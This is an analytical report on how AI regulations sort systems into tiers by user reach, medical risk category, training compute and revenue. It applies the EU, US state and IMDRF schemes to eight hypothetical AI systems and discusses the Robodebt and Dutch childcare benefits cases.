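The Digital Services Act counts "active recipients", a broader group than account holders. Anyone who sees content on a platform counts, even if they don't click. Users of a search engine count only if they submit a query and see the results, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). Companies should count each person once where possible, but the law does not allow them to track people for this purpose. Someone who uses a service on a phone and a laptop without logging in may therefore be counted twice.

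These choices can decide a service's tier. Technius, the company behind the adult video site Stripchat, reported about 31 million monthly users in 2023, after removing duplicate visitors and deducting another 49 percent for people who left after seeing one page. The Commission rejected the second deduction because the figure for unique visitors already excluded most such visits. It counted about 62 million users and designated the site. In August 2024, Technius recalculated the number for the same period as 37 million, below the threshold.

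The EU's General Court rejected the company's challenge on October 14, 2026, according to The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The court held that the Commission could reject a company's figures without prescribing a counting method, as long as it gave sufficient reasons. The later figure made no difference because a designation depends on the data available when the Commission makes it.

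The Commission has less freedom when it imposes its own method of counting users. Large services pay yearly fees for their supervision based on their numbers of users. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), TikTok challenged how the Commission had counted users to set the company's fee, and the Commission lost part of the case in the EU General Court. The Commission had relied on data from third-party services, and Eunews (2025) reports that the court objected because the regulation did not include this method. The Commission can adopt a binding method for the 45 million threshold but had not done so by November 2026.

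### Users that a count misses

#### One model behind many products

The Digital Services Act counts each service's users separately. If three apps use the same model and each has 20 million users in the EU, none reaches the threshold of 45 million, although the model may influence up to 60 million people.

Combining a model with a service already above the threshold does not necessarily solve the problem. The social network X is in the upper tier and has the chatbot Grok built in, but none of X's first three yearly risk reports assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualized images of children, at least 23,000 of which appeared on X. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system.

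#### Access through an interface for developers

Many companies connect their own software to a model through a developer interface. If 2,000 businesses do this and each serves 10,000 different customers, the model reaches 20 million people. Annex XIII's presumption does not apply, because the provider has only 2,000 registered business users. Yet it would apply to a provider with 10,000 self-employed customers who rarely use its model. A law could require business customers to report how many people they serve, but the provider could not easily avoid double-counting people who use several of their products.

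#### Copies of open-weight models

An open-weight model could have millions of users but hardly any registered ones, because anyone can download it and run it without registering. The number of downloads is a poor substitute for the number of users, since one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and people can pass on copies without the developer's knowledge.

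#### Agents and the people they affect

The Digital Services Act lets companies exclude bots from their user counts. If an agent searches the web for someone who is asleep, a search engine may exclude the agent as a bot, although the results still influence what that person buys or reads. As people delegate more searches to agents, a search engine's official user count could fall without any loss of influence.

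An agent also affects people who never chose to use it. If an employer's recruiting agent writes to 10,000 candidates, the provider may record a single business user. Counting the people affected would be more informative but harder, because they have no accounts and several employers' agents may contact the same person.

### A companion chatbot and an internal model

Suppose 50 million people in the EU use a companion chatbot each month. It acts as a friend or partner and remembers what they tell it. It has no tools and runs on an 8-billion-parameter model like Qwen3-8B, far below the compute thresholds for the upper tiers. Some users may become dependent on it or follow its bad advice in a crisis, and the number of such cases grows with the number of users.

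A reach threshold makes most sense for this kind of service, but the Digital Services Act may not cover it. A service counts as an online platform only if it spreads its users' content to the public, and as a search engine only if it searches the web. A chatbot that only holds private conversations appears to do neither. It could come under the law if its provider added web search or a public page where users share their characters.

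China's rules fit this case better because they apply specifically to human-like services. In addition to setting a user threshold, the draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

Where the Digital Services Act does apply, it can reveal similar risks. Google's 2026 risk assessment added the use of AI by people thinking about suicide or self-harm, as well as unhealthy relationships with chatbots, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

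At the other extreme, if a developer let only 400 employees use a highly capable model, none of the five user thresholds would apply. But one employee could misuse the model, a thief could steal its weights, or the model could break into outside networks while working as an agent. Misuse would be more likely with more users, but none of these dangers requires a large number of them.

Lowering the user threshold would not help much. A limit of 400 users would cover many harmless programs, and the developer could still avoid it by limiting access to 399 people. For this model, compute is the better trigger because a compute-based law like California's can apply before release and cover internal use.

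### Classification after release

A developer can forecast how many people will use a product, but can count them only after release. Popular services may also grow faster than the law can respond. ChatGPT search went from just below the EU threshold in one reporting period to more than two and a half times it in the next. The new duties will begin more than 14 months after OpenAI published that second figure. Regulators may request user numbers more often from a fast-growing service, but more frequent counts would not have settled what kind of service ChatGPT was.

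Regulating a product only once it has many users has advantages when harm builds gradually. It spares developers whose products never become popular, and it lets regulators study how people use a product, which may differ from what the provider intended. Regulation can also end when use falls, as in the EU, which must end a service's designation if the service stays below the threshold for a whole year.

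Some rare harms are almost impossible to find any earlier. If a chatbot seriously harms one in 10,000 users, the chance that a trial with 5,000 people produces no cases is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61.

Even if a case occurred, researchers could hardly tell whether the chatbot had caused it. With 20 million users and about 2,000 cases, they would be much more likely to find a pattern, provided the company gave them the data. The company could then change the design or add a warning for everyone still using the service.

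## Medical software classes based on decision influence and stakes

Regulators already classify medical software by something close to autonomy and by the seriousness of the medical situation. Their scheme comes from *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The scheme covers software with a medical purpose of its own, such as an app that assesses moles, but not software that controls a pacemaker or an infusion pump.

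### The Forum's grid

One axis of the grid is how much the software's output influences a medical decision. Software treats or diagnoses if its output leads to action immediately or soon. It drives care if it guides the next step, for example by helping a doctor reach a diagnosis or finding early signs of a disease. It informs care if it only lists options or gathers data, without triggering action soon.

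The other axis is the patient's situation. In a critical situation, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. In a serious one, errors can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or lasting harm, but there is usually time to notice them. In a non-serious one, accuracy matters less because the condition is minor or changes slowly.

| Situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
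|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A program's influence on a decision is not quite the same as its autonomy. A program that diagnoses strokes from brain scans is in Category IV even if a doctor reads every result, because the choice of treatment depends on the program's output.

The following three products are among IMDRF's own examples.

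| Product | Influence | Situation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| App that photographs a mole and tracks its growth, to add to a doctor's other information | Drives care | Critical | III |
| Program that analyzes heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat | Drives care | Serious | II |
| Program that stores blood pressure readings for later review | Informs care | Serious | I |

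If the mole app itself determines whether the mole is cancerous, it diagnoses instead of driving care and moves from Category III to IV, even though the patient and the disease are the same. A change of user can also raise the category. IMDRF treats a serious situation as critical if lay people use the software without professional support, so the heartbeat program would move from II to III if its maker offered it directly to patients.

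Software intended for several situations falls into the highest category that applies to any of them. A program used as a module in a larger system keeps its own category, whereas under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, linked agents would be assessed as one system.

The categories carry no legal duties. IMDRF intended them as a common vocabulary, and each country's law still determines what a manufacturer must do.

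### Rule 11 in EU law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Its Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Separate provisions cover software that monitors the body, and all remaining software is in class I.

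Manufacturers certify class I software themselves. For higher classes, they need a notified body, an independent organization that assesses products before sale. The class also affects how often the notified body samples the technical documentation, and class III devices generally require a clinical investigation, according to COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026). COCIR is a European trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment and health software.

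The current rule, Rule 11, classifies software mainly by the harm a decision could cause, and much less by the software's influence over that decision. A program that lists treatments for mild hay fever is in the Forum's lowest category, but Rule 11 puts it in class IIa because a doctor may use the list to choose a treatment. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* concludes that almost no medical device software is in class I. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the rule has moved even most apps that help patients manage their own conditions into a higher class.

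The class also determines whether an AI device is high-risk under the AI Act, because Article 6(1) applies only if product law requires a third-party assessment. AI software in class IIa or above is therefore high-risk, while class I software normally is not high-risk under this article. Rule 11 leaves so little software in class I that nearly all AI software with a medical purpose is high-risk.

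### The Commission's proposed revision

On December 16, 2025, the Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025), which Parliament and the Council must approve. It would make class I the default for software and add the Forum's terms to Rule 11. The table shows the most lenient reading of the new text, which COCIR quotes in full.

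| Situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | I | I |

The classes in the bottom row are uncertain. The proposal assigns class IIa to software for a disease or condition "in a non-serious situation", without limiting this to software that treats or diagnoses. COCIR points out that the highest class prevails when several parts of the rule apply, so all three cells could become IIa, leaving class I almost empty. Gleiss Lutz sees the same risk. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts little change, because almost all medical software would still be in class IIa or higher.

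COCIR also objects that the line between driving and informing care is too vague for a law. Manufacturers write the intended purpose themselves and could describe a product as "informing" to get a lower class. The concern is reasonable, but COCIR overstates it by claiming that the distinction would decide whether software stays in class I. In the proposed text, the distinction matters only in critical situations, where it separates IIb from IIa. On the lenient reading, software that helps a doctor to diagnose a minor condition stays in class I, while software that diagnoses the condition itself does not. A manufacturer that chose the first description would need no notified body and would also avoid high-risk status under the AI Act.

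The proposal would also have weakened this link to the AI Act by moving medical devices to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. Parliament backed the move on March 26, 2026, according to Medical Device Network. But in the final negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and the Council agreed on May 7 to leave medical devices where they were. The agreement lets the Commission limit the Act's application where device law gives equivalent protection, according to Gleiss Lutz.

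### Evidence of inconsistent classification

The Commission proposed the revision partly because manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities interpret the current rule differently. Some of this disagreement is already visible in the Forum's examples. One is a program for elderly patients that analyzes data from wearable sensors, identifies a rapid heartbeat or signs of a respiratory infection, and alerts caregivers. The Forum puts it in Category I because it supposedly only informs care in a serious situation.

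Yet IMDRF's definition of driving care includes identifying early signs of a disease, which would put the program in Category II. If the caregivers are lay people without professional support, the situation counts as critical and the program moves to Category III. An assessor could use the same document to justify any of the three categories.

### The US exemption for reviewable advice

US law exempts some software for clinicians from device regulation altogether. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, interprets it. The software must meet four conditions:

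1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

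Small differences decide which products the agency regulates, as these examples from the guidance show.

| FDA does not enforce device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Suggests treatments for an irregular heartbeat already diagnosed in a report | Detects the irregular heartbeat in the electrical signal |
| Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
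| Estimates the risk of a future heart attack or similar event | Estimates the risk for the next 24 hours |

The products in the left column must also meet the remaining conditions, with one exception. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options may not fully meet the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate.

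The 24-hour prediction fails because a clinician facing an emergency is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The FDA also notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. According to National Law Review, the 2026 guidance mostly treats urgency as a factor in whether independent review is possible, instead of ruling out urgent uses under the third condition.

To make review possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data they relied on and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unusual patient information. Software that advises patients or caregivers cannot qualify, even if its explanations are clear.

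The exemption depends on whether the software enables a clinician to review its advice, not on whether the clinician does so. A regulator can therefore check whether software qualifies before release. California's test of human involvement can't be checked that early because it requires a reviewer to analyze the output. But a hospital could buy exempt software and give its doctors only ten seconds per patient, which would make their review nominal.

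### Autonomy and oversight in newer proposals

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) treats autonomy separately from influence. Three of its four degrees of autonomy (non-autonomous, supervised and autonomous) resemble levels on the OECD's scale. The fourth, conditional autonomy, describes software that acts alone only for certain results.

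IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy is a program that searches health records for people with prediabetes, an early stage of diabetes. Clinicians review everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The program does not flag anyone below it, so clinicians do not review those people, just as the recruiter never opened the files of the 380 job applicants. IMDRF still considers the risk fairly low because the condition is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to detect it.

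The document covers many features besides autonomy, including the user's expertise, how well the software explains its output and whether it can retrain itself. IMDRF does not combine these features into a category, and it doubts that rigid categories are always possible or useful. It also notes that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability of a software failure, so it suggests assuming that the software will fail and estimating the harm that would follow. This helps explain why the 2014 grid has an axis for seriousness but none for the likelihood of error.

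COCIR wants to base Rule 11 on oversight by a health care professional instead of the distinction between driving and informing care.

| Oversight | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | III | IIb | I |
| Health care professional | IIa | IIa | I |

An inspector can check whether a professional sees the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it. This test is more concrete than asking whether software "drives" care. But the change would lower many products' classes, which would benefit COCIR's members. The stroke program would fall from class III to IIa if a doctor reviewed its results, although a hurried doctor may simply accept them.

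COCIR presents its grid as consistent with the Forum's 2025 document, which recommends categorizing software by its risk before any safeguards. The grid follows this advice if a doctor's review is part of the product's intended use, but not if the review is a safeguard added to make the product safer.

### General-purpose and frequently updated models

All these schemes require a manufacturer to say what its software is for. In IMDRF's template, the manufacturer names the disease, patients, users, setting, inputs and outputs. IMDRF advises against general or open-ended wording. The provider of a general-purpose assistant cannot fill in such a template without leaving out most of what the assistant does.

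This makes the result depend heavily on marketing. A chatbot sold with no stated medical purpose falls outside IMDRF's definition of medical software, even if millions of people ask it about chest pain. If the company advertises the same chatbot for diagnosing any illness, the rule on multiple situations puts it in Category IV.

The US exemption poses a different difficulty for a company that builds a clinical tool on another developer's language model. The FDA recommends describing the underlying data so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their patients, but the company may not know what data the model was trained on.

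A product may also no longer fit its category after an update. Under the 2014 scheme, a manufacturer reconsiders the category when a change alters the statement of what the software does. A new model may change the software's answers to the same medical questions without altering that statement. The 2025 document adds that some software retrains itself and that a change may apply to a single patient, so two copies of one product may no longer behave alike.

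A draft by IMDRF (2025) covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, so that a regulator can review them in advance. Such plans suit a company that intends to retrain a scan-reading program every year, but they are less suitable for a tool built on another developer's model, which that developer may replace for reasons unrelated to medicine.

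### A grid compared with a count

The Future of Life Institute's count of strong properties does not include how serious the situation is, so a program that chooses songs could get the same result as one that chooses drug doses. The Forum's grid separates them because it has one axis for influence and another for stakes.

The arithmetic of the two schemes is more similar than it looks. If i is the degree of influence from 1 (informs) to 3 (treats or diagnoses), and s is the seriousness of the situation from 1 to 3, every cell of the Forum's grid follows from

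category = max(1, i + s − 2).

Apart from the minimum of 1, this is a sum of points, so it shares a weakness with the institute's count: different risks can be grouped together. For example, Category II contains software that informs care in a critical situation, drives it in a serious one or provides treatment in a non-serious one. IMDRF's method differs from the institute's mainly in counting stakes and giving each factor three levels instead of two.

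A grid can also make the importance of professional oversight depend on the stakes, which a sum of fixed points cannot do. In COCIR's version, removing the professional raises software by two classes in a critical situation, one in a serious situation and none in a non-serious one. In the institute's tiers, by contrast, strong autonomy always adds one to the count.

Other fields could adopt this structure, but they may lack two of medicine's advantages. Doctors broadly agree on how to rank outcomes by severity, with death and permanent disability as the worst, and most medical products serve a known group of patients. A general agent may handle a trivial request and a critical one within the same hour. If regulators applied the Forum's rule on multiple situations, the critical request would determine the agent's category for everything it did.

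Regulators could instead apply the grid to each kind of action, as they could with the OECD's levels. The provider would then have to list and rate the agent's actions before selling the agent, and the regulator would need a rule for unlisted actions, perhaps requiring approval until someone has rated them.

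## Eight AI systems classified under each scheme

These schemes could classify the same product very differently. The comparison below uses eight hypothetical systems, some of which resemble real products.

### The assumed facts

| No. | System | Training compute (FLOP) | Company's yearly revenue | Users | Permissions | Intended purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protein-structure predictor | 10^22 | $2 billion | 300,000 a month in the EU | Returns a predicted structure | Research in biology |
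| 2 | CV-ranking tool | 1.7 × 10^24 | $50 million | 3,000 employers | Ranks applicants; a recruiter decides | Recruitment |
| 3 | Securities-trading bot | 10^20 | $800 million | One firm | Places orders alone within a spending limit | Trading the firm's own money |
| 4 | General chatbot | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | 50 million a month in the EU | Answers in text, with no tools or web search | Any task, with no use excluded |
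| 5 | Coding agent | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | 400,000 a month in the EU | Edits files and runs commands, each after approval | Programming only |
| 6 | Same scaffold on a start-up's open-weight model | 5 × 10^24 | $20 million | 50,000 known, plus unknown copies | Same as system 5 | Programming only |
| 7 | Emergency triage agent | 1.7 × 10^24 | $30 million | 40 hospitals | Reorders the waiting list; a nurse can overrule it | Ranking emergency patients |
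| 8 | Research agent | 5 × 10^26 | $10 billion | 400 of the laboratory's staff, in California and the EU | Runs experiments for days without approval | AI research inside the laboratory |

Systems 2 and 7 each run on a model that another developer trained. The other companies trained their own models, and none of the eight companies has another AI product. Systems 1, 3 and 7 each match human experts at a single task. Systems 4, 5, 6 and 8 match them across many fields, as the Future of Life Institute judged o3 to do. System 2 ranks applicants less reliably than an experienced recruiter.

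### The results

The A-G-I column gives the Future of Life Institute's tier, which is based on how many of the three traits of autonomy, generality and intelligence the institute counts in a system. The state column covers California, New York and Illinois, whose definitions are nearly identical. The last column uses the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Bold marks each scheme's upper tier. For the institute, that means RT-3 and RT-4. A question mark means that competent readers could disagree.

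| System | A-G-I | EU use | EU compute | State laws | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protein predictor | RT-1 | None | None | None | Below |
| 2. CV-ranking tool | RT-0 (?) | **High-risk** | General-purpose | None | Below |
| 3. Trading bot | RT-2 (?) | None | None | None | Below |
| 4. Chatbot | RT-2 (?) | **High-risk** (?) | **Systemic risk** | **Full duties** | Above, but probably not covered (?) |
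| 5. Coding agent | RT-2 (?) | Transparency | **Systemic risk** | **Full duties** | Below |
| 6. Start-up's version | RT-2 (?) | Transparency | General-purpose | None | Below |
| 7. Triage agent | RT-2 (?) | **High-risk** | General-purpose | None | Below |
| 8. Research agent | **RT-3** | None | None (?) | **Full duties** | Below |

Six of the nine question marks are in the A-G-I column, where someone has to judge whether each property is strong. The state column has none, because a company can look up its own training compute and revenue.

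### Recruitment and emergency care

The CV-ranking tool and the triage agent are high-risk in the EU because of their purpose, regardless of model size. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe a tool very similar to system 2 and class it as high-risk, even though users may overrule its rankings, because the rankings are a primary input to the decision.

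The triage agent can be high-risk in two ways. If it assesses patients clinically, it may be a medical device, and Article 6(1) then applies if device law requires a third-party assessment. Otherwise, point 5(d) of Annex III covers it as a system for ranking emergency patients. The rules for products under Article 6(1) apply later, so an agent that makes clinical judgments could have eight months longer to comply than one that only sorts the queue. In the medical regulators' grid, the agent would be in Category III or IV, since its patients may be in a critical condition.

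Neither company has duties under the compute-based rules. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds an agent on another firm's model, there are two things to regulate, the model and the system, and they often have different providers. In this case, the EU's lighter duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's developer.

The institute's count puts the CV-ranking tool two tiers below the triage agent. The tool is weak in all three properties, although a reader who thought it ranked applicants as well as a human expert would move it to RT-1. An inaccurate version would have no duties, so improving the tool could add some. The triage agent is strong in intelligence and arguably in autonomy, because it reorders the list unless a nurse steps in. If the nurse's power to overrule it counts as significant oversight, the agent drops to RT-1.

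### The chatbot

The chatbot is in more upper tiers than any other system, but its place in the EU's high-risk tier is disputed. Under the Commission's draft, a system offered for every kind of task counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless its provider consistently excludes them. In *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte reads the draft the same way and calls it the best available guide to how authorities will act.

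Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), argues that users define the purpose of tools such as ChatGPT by choosing what to do with them. On this view, a chatbot would not automatically be high-risk, but a customer who puts it to a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. This describes how people use chatbots, but it fits poorly with Article 3(12), under which the provider sets the purpose. The Commission's reading therefore seems stronger for a provider that excludes no uses.

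If DLA Piper is right, the chatbot is still subject to transparency duties under Article 50. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on these duties on July 20, 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act*, a provider must tell people that they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction, and a line in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough.

System 4, the chatbot, has 50 million users, which exceeds the reach threshold. The gaming platform Roblox entered the Digital Services Act's upper tier with about 46.6 million, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. But the Act probably does not cover system 4 because, like the companion chatbot described earlier, it cannot search the web and only holds private conversations.

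Vermeulen and Lemoine leave open whether the Commission could designate a chat function on its own. They note that it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, which suggests that private conversation alone is not enough. Their argument that ChatGPT's chat function may be a "related system" doesn't apply to system 4, which has no search engine or platform for the chat to be related to.

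Training the model took 30 times the EU's compute threshold and three times the states', and the company's revenue is 20 times the $500 million that makes a frontier developer "large". The company built its own model into its product, so it has the duties for both the model and the system, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. The chatbot is RT-2 under the institute's test of autonomy but could be RT-3 under Aguirre's, which also counts systems that someone could easily make autonomous.

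### One scaffold on two models

Systems 5 and 6 have the same tools, the same approval step and expert ability in many fields, so the institute's count puts them in the same tier. The EU's use-based rules also treat them alike, because programming is not a listed use and both providers limit their product to it in all their materials. Nannini and colleagues likewise assign coding agents only transparency duties under the AI Act, though the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may apply if the agent's code ends up in digital products.

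The two agents differ only under the compute-based rules. System 5's model took 60 times as much computation as system 6's. System 5's developer has the EU's systemic-risk duties and the full duties in all three states, while the start-up behind system 6 has only the lighter EU duties and no state duties. If the start-up uses a free and open-source license, Article 53 of the AI Act exempts it from most of the documentation but still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

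Both agents' A-G-I classifications are disputable because users can switch off the approval step. Each agent is RT-2 under the institute's test and RT-3 under Aguirre's. Aguirre's reading is especially persuasive for system 6 if the start-up also publishes the scaffold, since anyone who downloads it can delete the approval step.

### The trading bot and the protein predictor

The institute gives financial trading bots as an example of strong autonomy, so system 3 is at least RT-1. It rises to RT-2 if it also trades as well as a human expert. I have assumed it does, but this is hard to establish because a few good years may be luck.

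No other scheme puts the bot in a tier. Trading a firm's own money is not a listed use in the EU, and the bot's training compute is tiny. The firm has $800 million in revenue, but the state laws don't cover it because it has not trained a frontier model. The bot is still regulated, since EU financial law has its own rules for algorithmic trading.

The protein predictor is RT-1 because the institute classified AlphaFold as RT-1. The EU's duties for general-purpose models do not apply to it, and more computation would not necessarily change that, because protein structures are not among the outputs listed in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025).

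### The agent inside the laboratory

The research agent is strong in all three properties, so the institute's rules would require an authority to approve a safety plan before the laboratory trained the model. The state laws also cover it, because their definitions depend on training and revenue, not on release.

The EU compute cell is less certain, even though the model's training compute was 50 times the threshold. Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts a company's own model from the duties for models if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The laboratory could also invoke the Act's exemption for systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research.

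Whether these arguments succeed depends on the agent's work. If the agent only studies mathematical questions about neural networks, the exemption for internal processes probably applies. If it designs the laboratory's next commercial model, a regulator could argue that its work is essential to a product. The table assumes that the laboratory sells nothing based on the agent's research, an assumption that favors the exemption.

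### Published classifications of agents

In one of the more detailed attempts to apply EU law to agents, Nannini and colleagues sort them into nine categories by deployment. For each category, they list what the agent does, which outside systems it uses and which laws this triggers. They conclude that an agent's legal position depends on its field, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its architecture.

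Their results match the use column for recruitment and coding agents and show how broad a product category can be. A finance agent is high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, but not if it processes invoices. They advise providers to start with a complete list of an agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They add that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. This would be a serious problem for the triage agent if it kept learning from new patients.

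The scheme by Liu and colleagues, which companies use to rate agents they build for themselves, separates the eight systems much less. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the sensitivity of its data and whether people can undo its actions, and puts the agent in the top tier if it scores a 3 on any of them.

At least five of the eight systems would get a 3 on something:

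- The CV-ranking tool and the triage agent process regulated personal data.
- The trading bot can carry out transactions by itself.
- The chatbot is open to the public.
- The research agent works without real-time oversight.

Such a rule joins twelve conditions with OR, so it becomes easy to trigger. If an agent had a 10 percent chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, and the scores were independent, its chance of reaching the top tier would be

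1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72.

Liu and colleagues chose this rule because averaging can hide a serious risk. The rule is reasonable for a company choosing its own precautions, but a law that used it could put most agents in the strictest tier.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows what happens if one fact about a system changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Scheme affected | Before | After |
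|---|---|---|---|
| System 5 stops asking for approval | A-G-I | RT-2 | RT-3 |
| System 2 rejects applicants without a recruiter | A-G-I | RT-0 | RT-1 |
| System 5's company markets it for hiring | EU use | Transparency | High-risk |
| The start-up trains system 6 further, to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | EU compute | General-purpose | Systemic risk |
| System 5's company has revenue of only $400 million | State laws | Full duties | Lighter duties |
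| System 4 can search the web | Reach | Probably not covered | Covered |

Each change alters a system's classification in only one column. Removing the approval step makes system 5 far more autonomous, but its purpose, training compute, revenue and number of users stay the same. The institute's rules for RT-3 would require approval before training, but the company could not get that approval in time if it removed the approval step after training.

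Marketing the coding agent for hiring, for example to mark job applicants' programming tests, changes its EU tier even if the code stays the same. The European Commission's draft classes a similar system, which scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview, as high-risk. The company would then have the provider's duties. If a reseller changed the purpose instead, the reseller would have those duties. A business that puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk may also become its provider.

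System 6 would exceed 10^25 FLOP with only a little more than twice its original computation. The start-up would then take on the systemic-risk duties and lose the exemption for open-source models. It could argue that its model is not among the most advanced, since the models in systems 4 and 5 took about 27 times as much computation. The model would still need roughly nine times more computation to reach the states' threshold, and even then the start-up's low revenue would limit it to the lighter duties.

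A change in what the start-up discloses could also affect other companies. Suppose a customer trains the open-weight model further with 10^23 FLOP, or 2 percent of the original total. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes a fallback limit of a third of 10^23 FLOP, which applies if the customer cannot find out or estimate the original total. In that case, the customer would exceed the limit and become the provider of a new model.

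Some changes affect more than one scheme. If the triage agent listed patients with their locations and temperatures but did not rank them, it could leave the EU's high-risk tier, because the Commission's draft exempts a similar tool for emergency sites. It would also stop acting on its own, so it would lose its strong autonomy and drop to RT-1 or lower.

### Where the schemes agree

The next table compares the upper tiers in pairs, using the more likely reading of each disputed cell. It omits reach because, on those readings, none of the eight systems falls in that scheme's upper tier.

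| Pair of schemes | Systems in both upper tiers | Systems in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute and state laws | 4, 5 | 4, 5, 8 |
| A-G-I and state laws | 8 | 4, 5, 8 |
| EU use and EU compute | 4 | 2, 4, 5, 7 |
| EU use and state laws | 4 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 |
| A-G-I and EU compute | None | 4, 5, 8 |
| A-G-I and EU use | None | 2, 4, 7, 8 |

The EU's compute tier and the state laws produce the most similar classifications, as expected, since both start with training compute. Of the eight systems, they differ only on the research agent, because the EU's duties depend on how the laboratory uses the model. They would also differ on a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, or on a frontier laboratory with little revenue.

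The chatbot is the only system that falls under both the EU's use-based tier and the compute-based rules, and its high-risk status is disputed. If its provider clearly excluded recruitment and other high-risk uses, no system would fall under both. The use-based tier would contain only the CV-ranking tool and the triage agent, which run on small models, and the compute-based tiers would contain only products without a listed use.

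How the institute's scheme compares with the others depends on where its upper tier begins. If RT-2 also counts, that tier contains every system except the protein predictor and the CV-ranking tool. It then includes all three systems with full duties under the state laws, but also the trading bot, the start-up's coding agent and the triage agent. The eight systems were chosen to differ from one another, so the table shows where the schemes can disagree, not how often they would disagree about products on the market.

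The protein predictor, the trading bot and the start-up's coding agent are not in the upper tier of any scheme. No single change in the table would move the first two into one. The start-up's agent stays out because it asks for approval, has no listed use and was trained with half the compute of the EU's threshold. A user could switch off the approval step in a minute, and that alone would make it RT-3.

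## Which harms each trigger catches and misses

A law can miss a harm in four ways:

- No tier applies. The companion chatbot, for example, is far below the compute thresholds for the upper tiers and probably outside the Digital Services Act.
- The duty falls on the wrong party. The US state laws bind the developer of a frontier model, but not a company that builds agents on it.
- The duty comes too late. Better security is useless once a developer has published a model's weights.
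- The duty does not address the harm. A notice that a chatbot is an AI system does not make its medical advice any safer.

Lowering a threshold helps only when no tier applies. In the other cases, legislators have to change who bears the duty, when it begins or what it requires.

### Unfair decisions by simple software

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. People on benefits reported their income every two weeks, while the tax office held yearly totals. The software divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each two-week period.

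Suppose a student earned A$1,000 every two weeks for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The software spread the A$13,000 total evenly over the year, so it assumed an income of A$500 in every two-week period, including those in which the student earned nothing. The government then demanded money back unless the student could prove otherwise. In 2021, a judge of Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

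The EU AI Act would probably not cover such a scheme, because people wrote the rule and the software inferred nothing. Its calculation was no more complex than the temperature forecast that the Commission's guidelines exclude. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to automated decisions whether or not the software is AI, so in the EU it could have covered every debt the software raised without an official taking a real part in the decision.

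The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved more advanced software. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk of error or fraud. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications without seeing the reasons for the scores. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised a score. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

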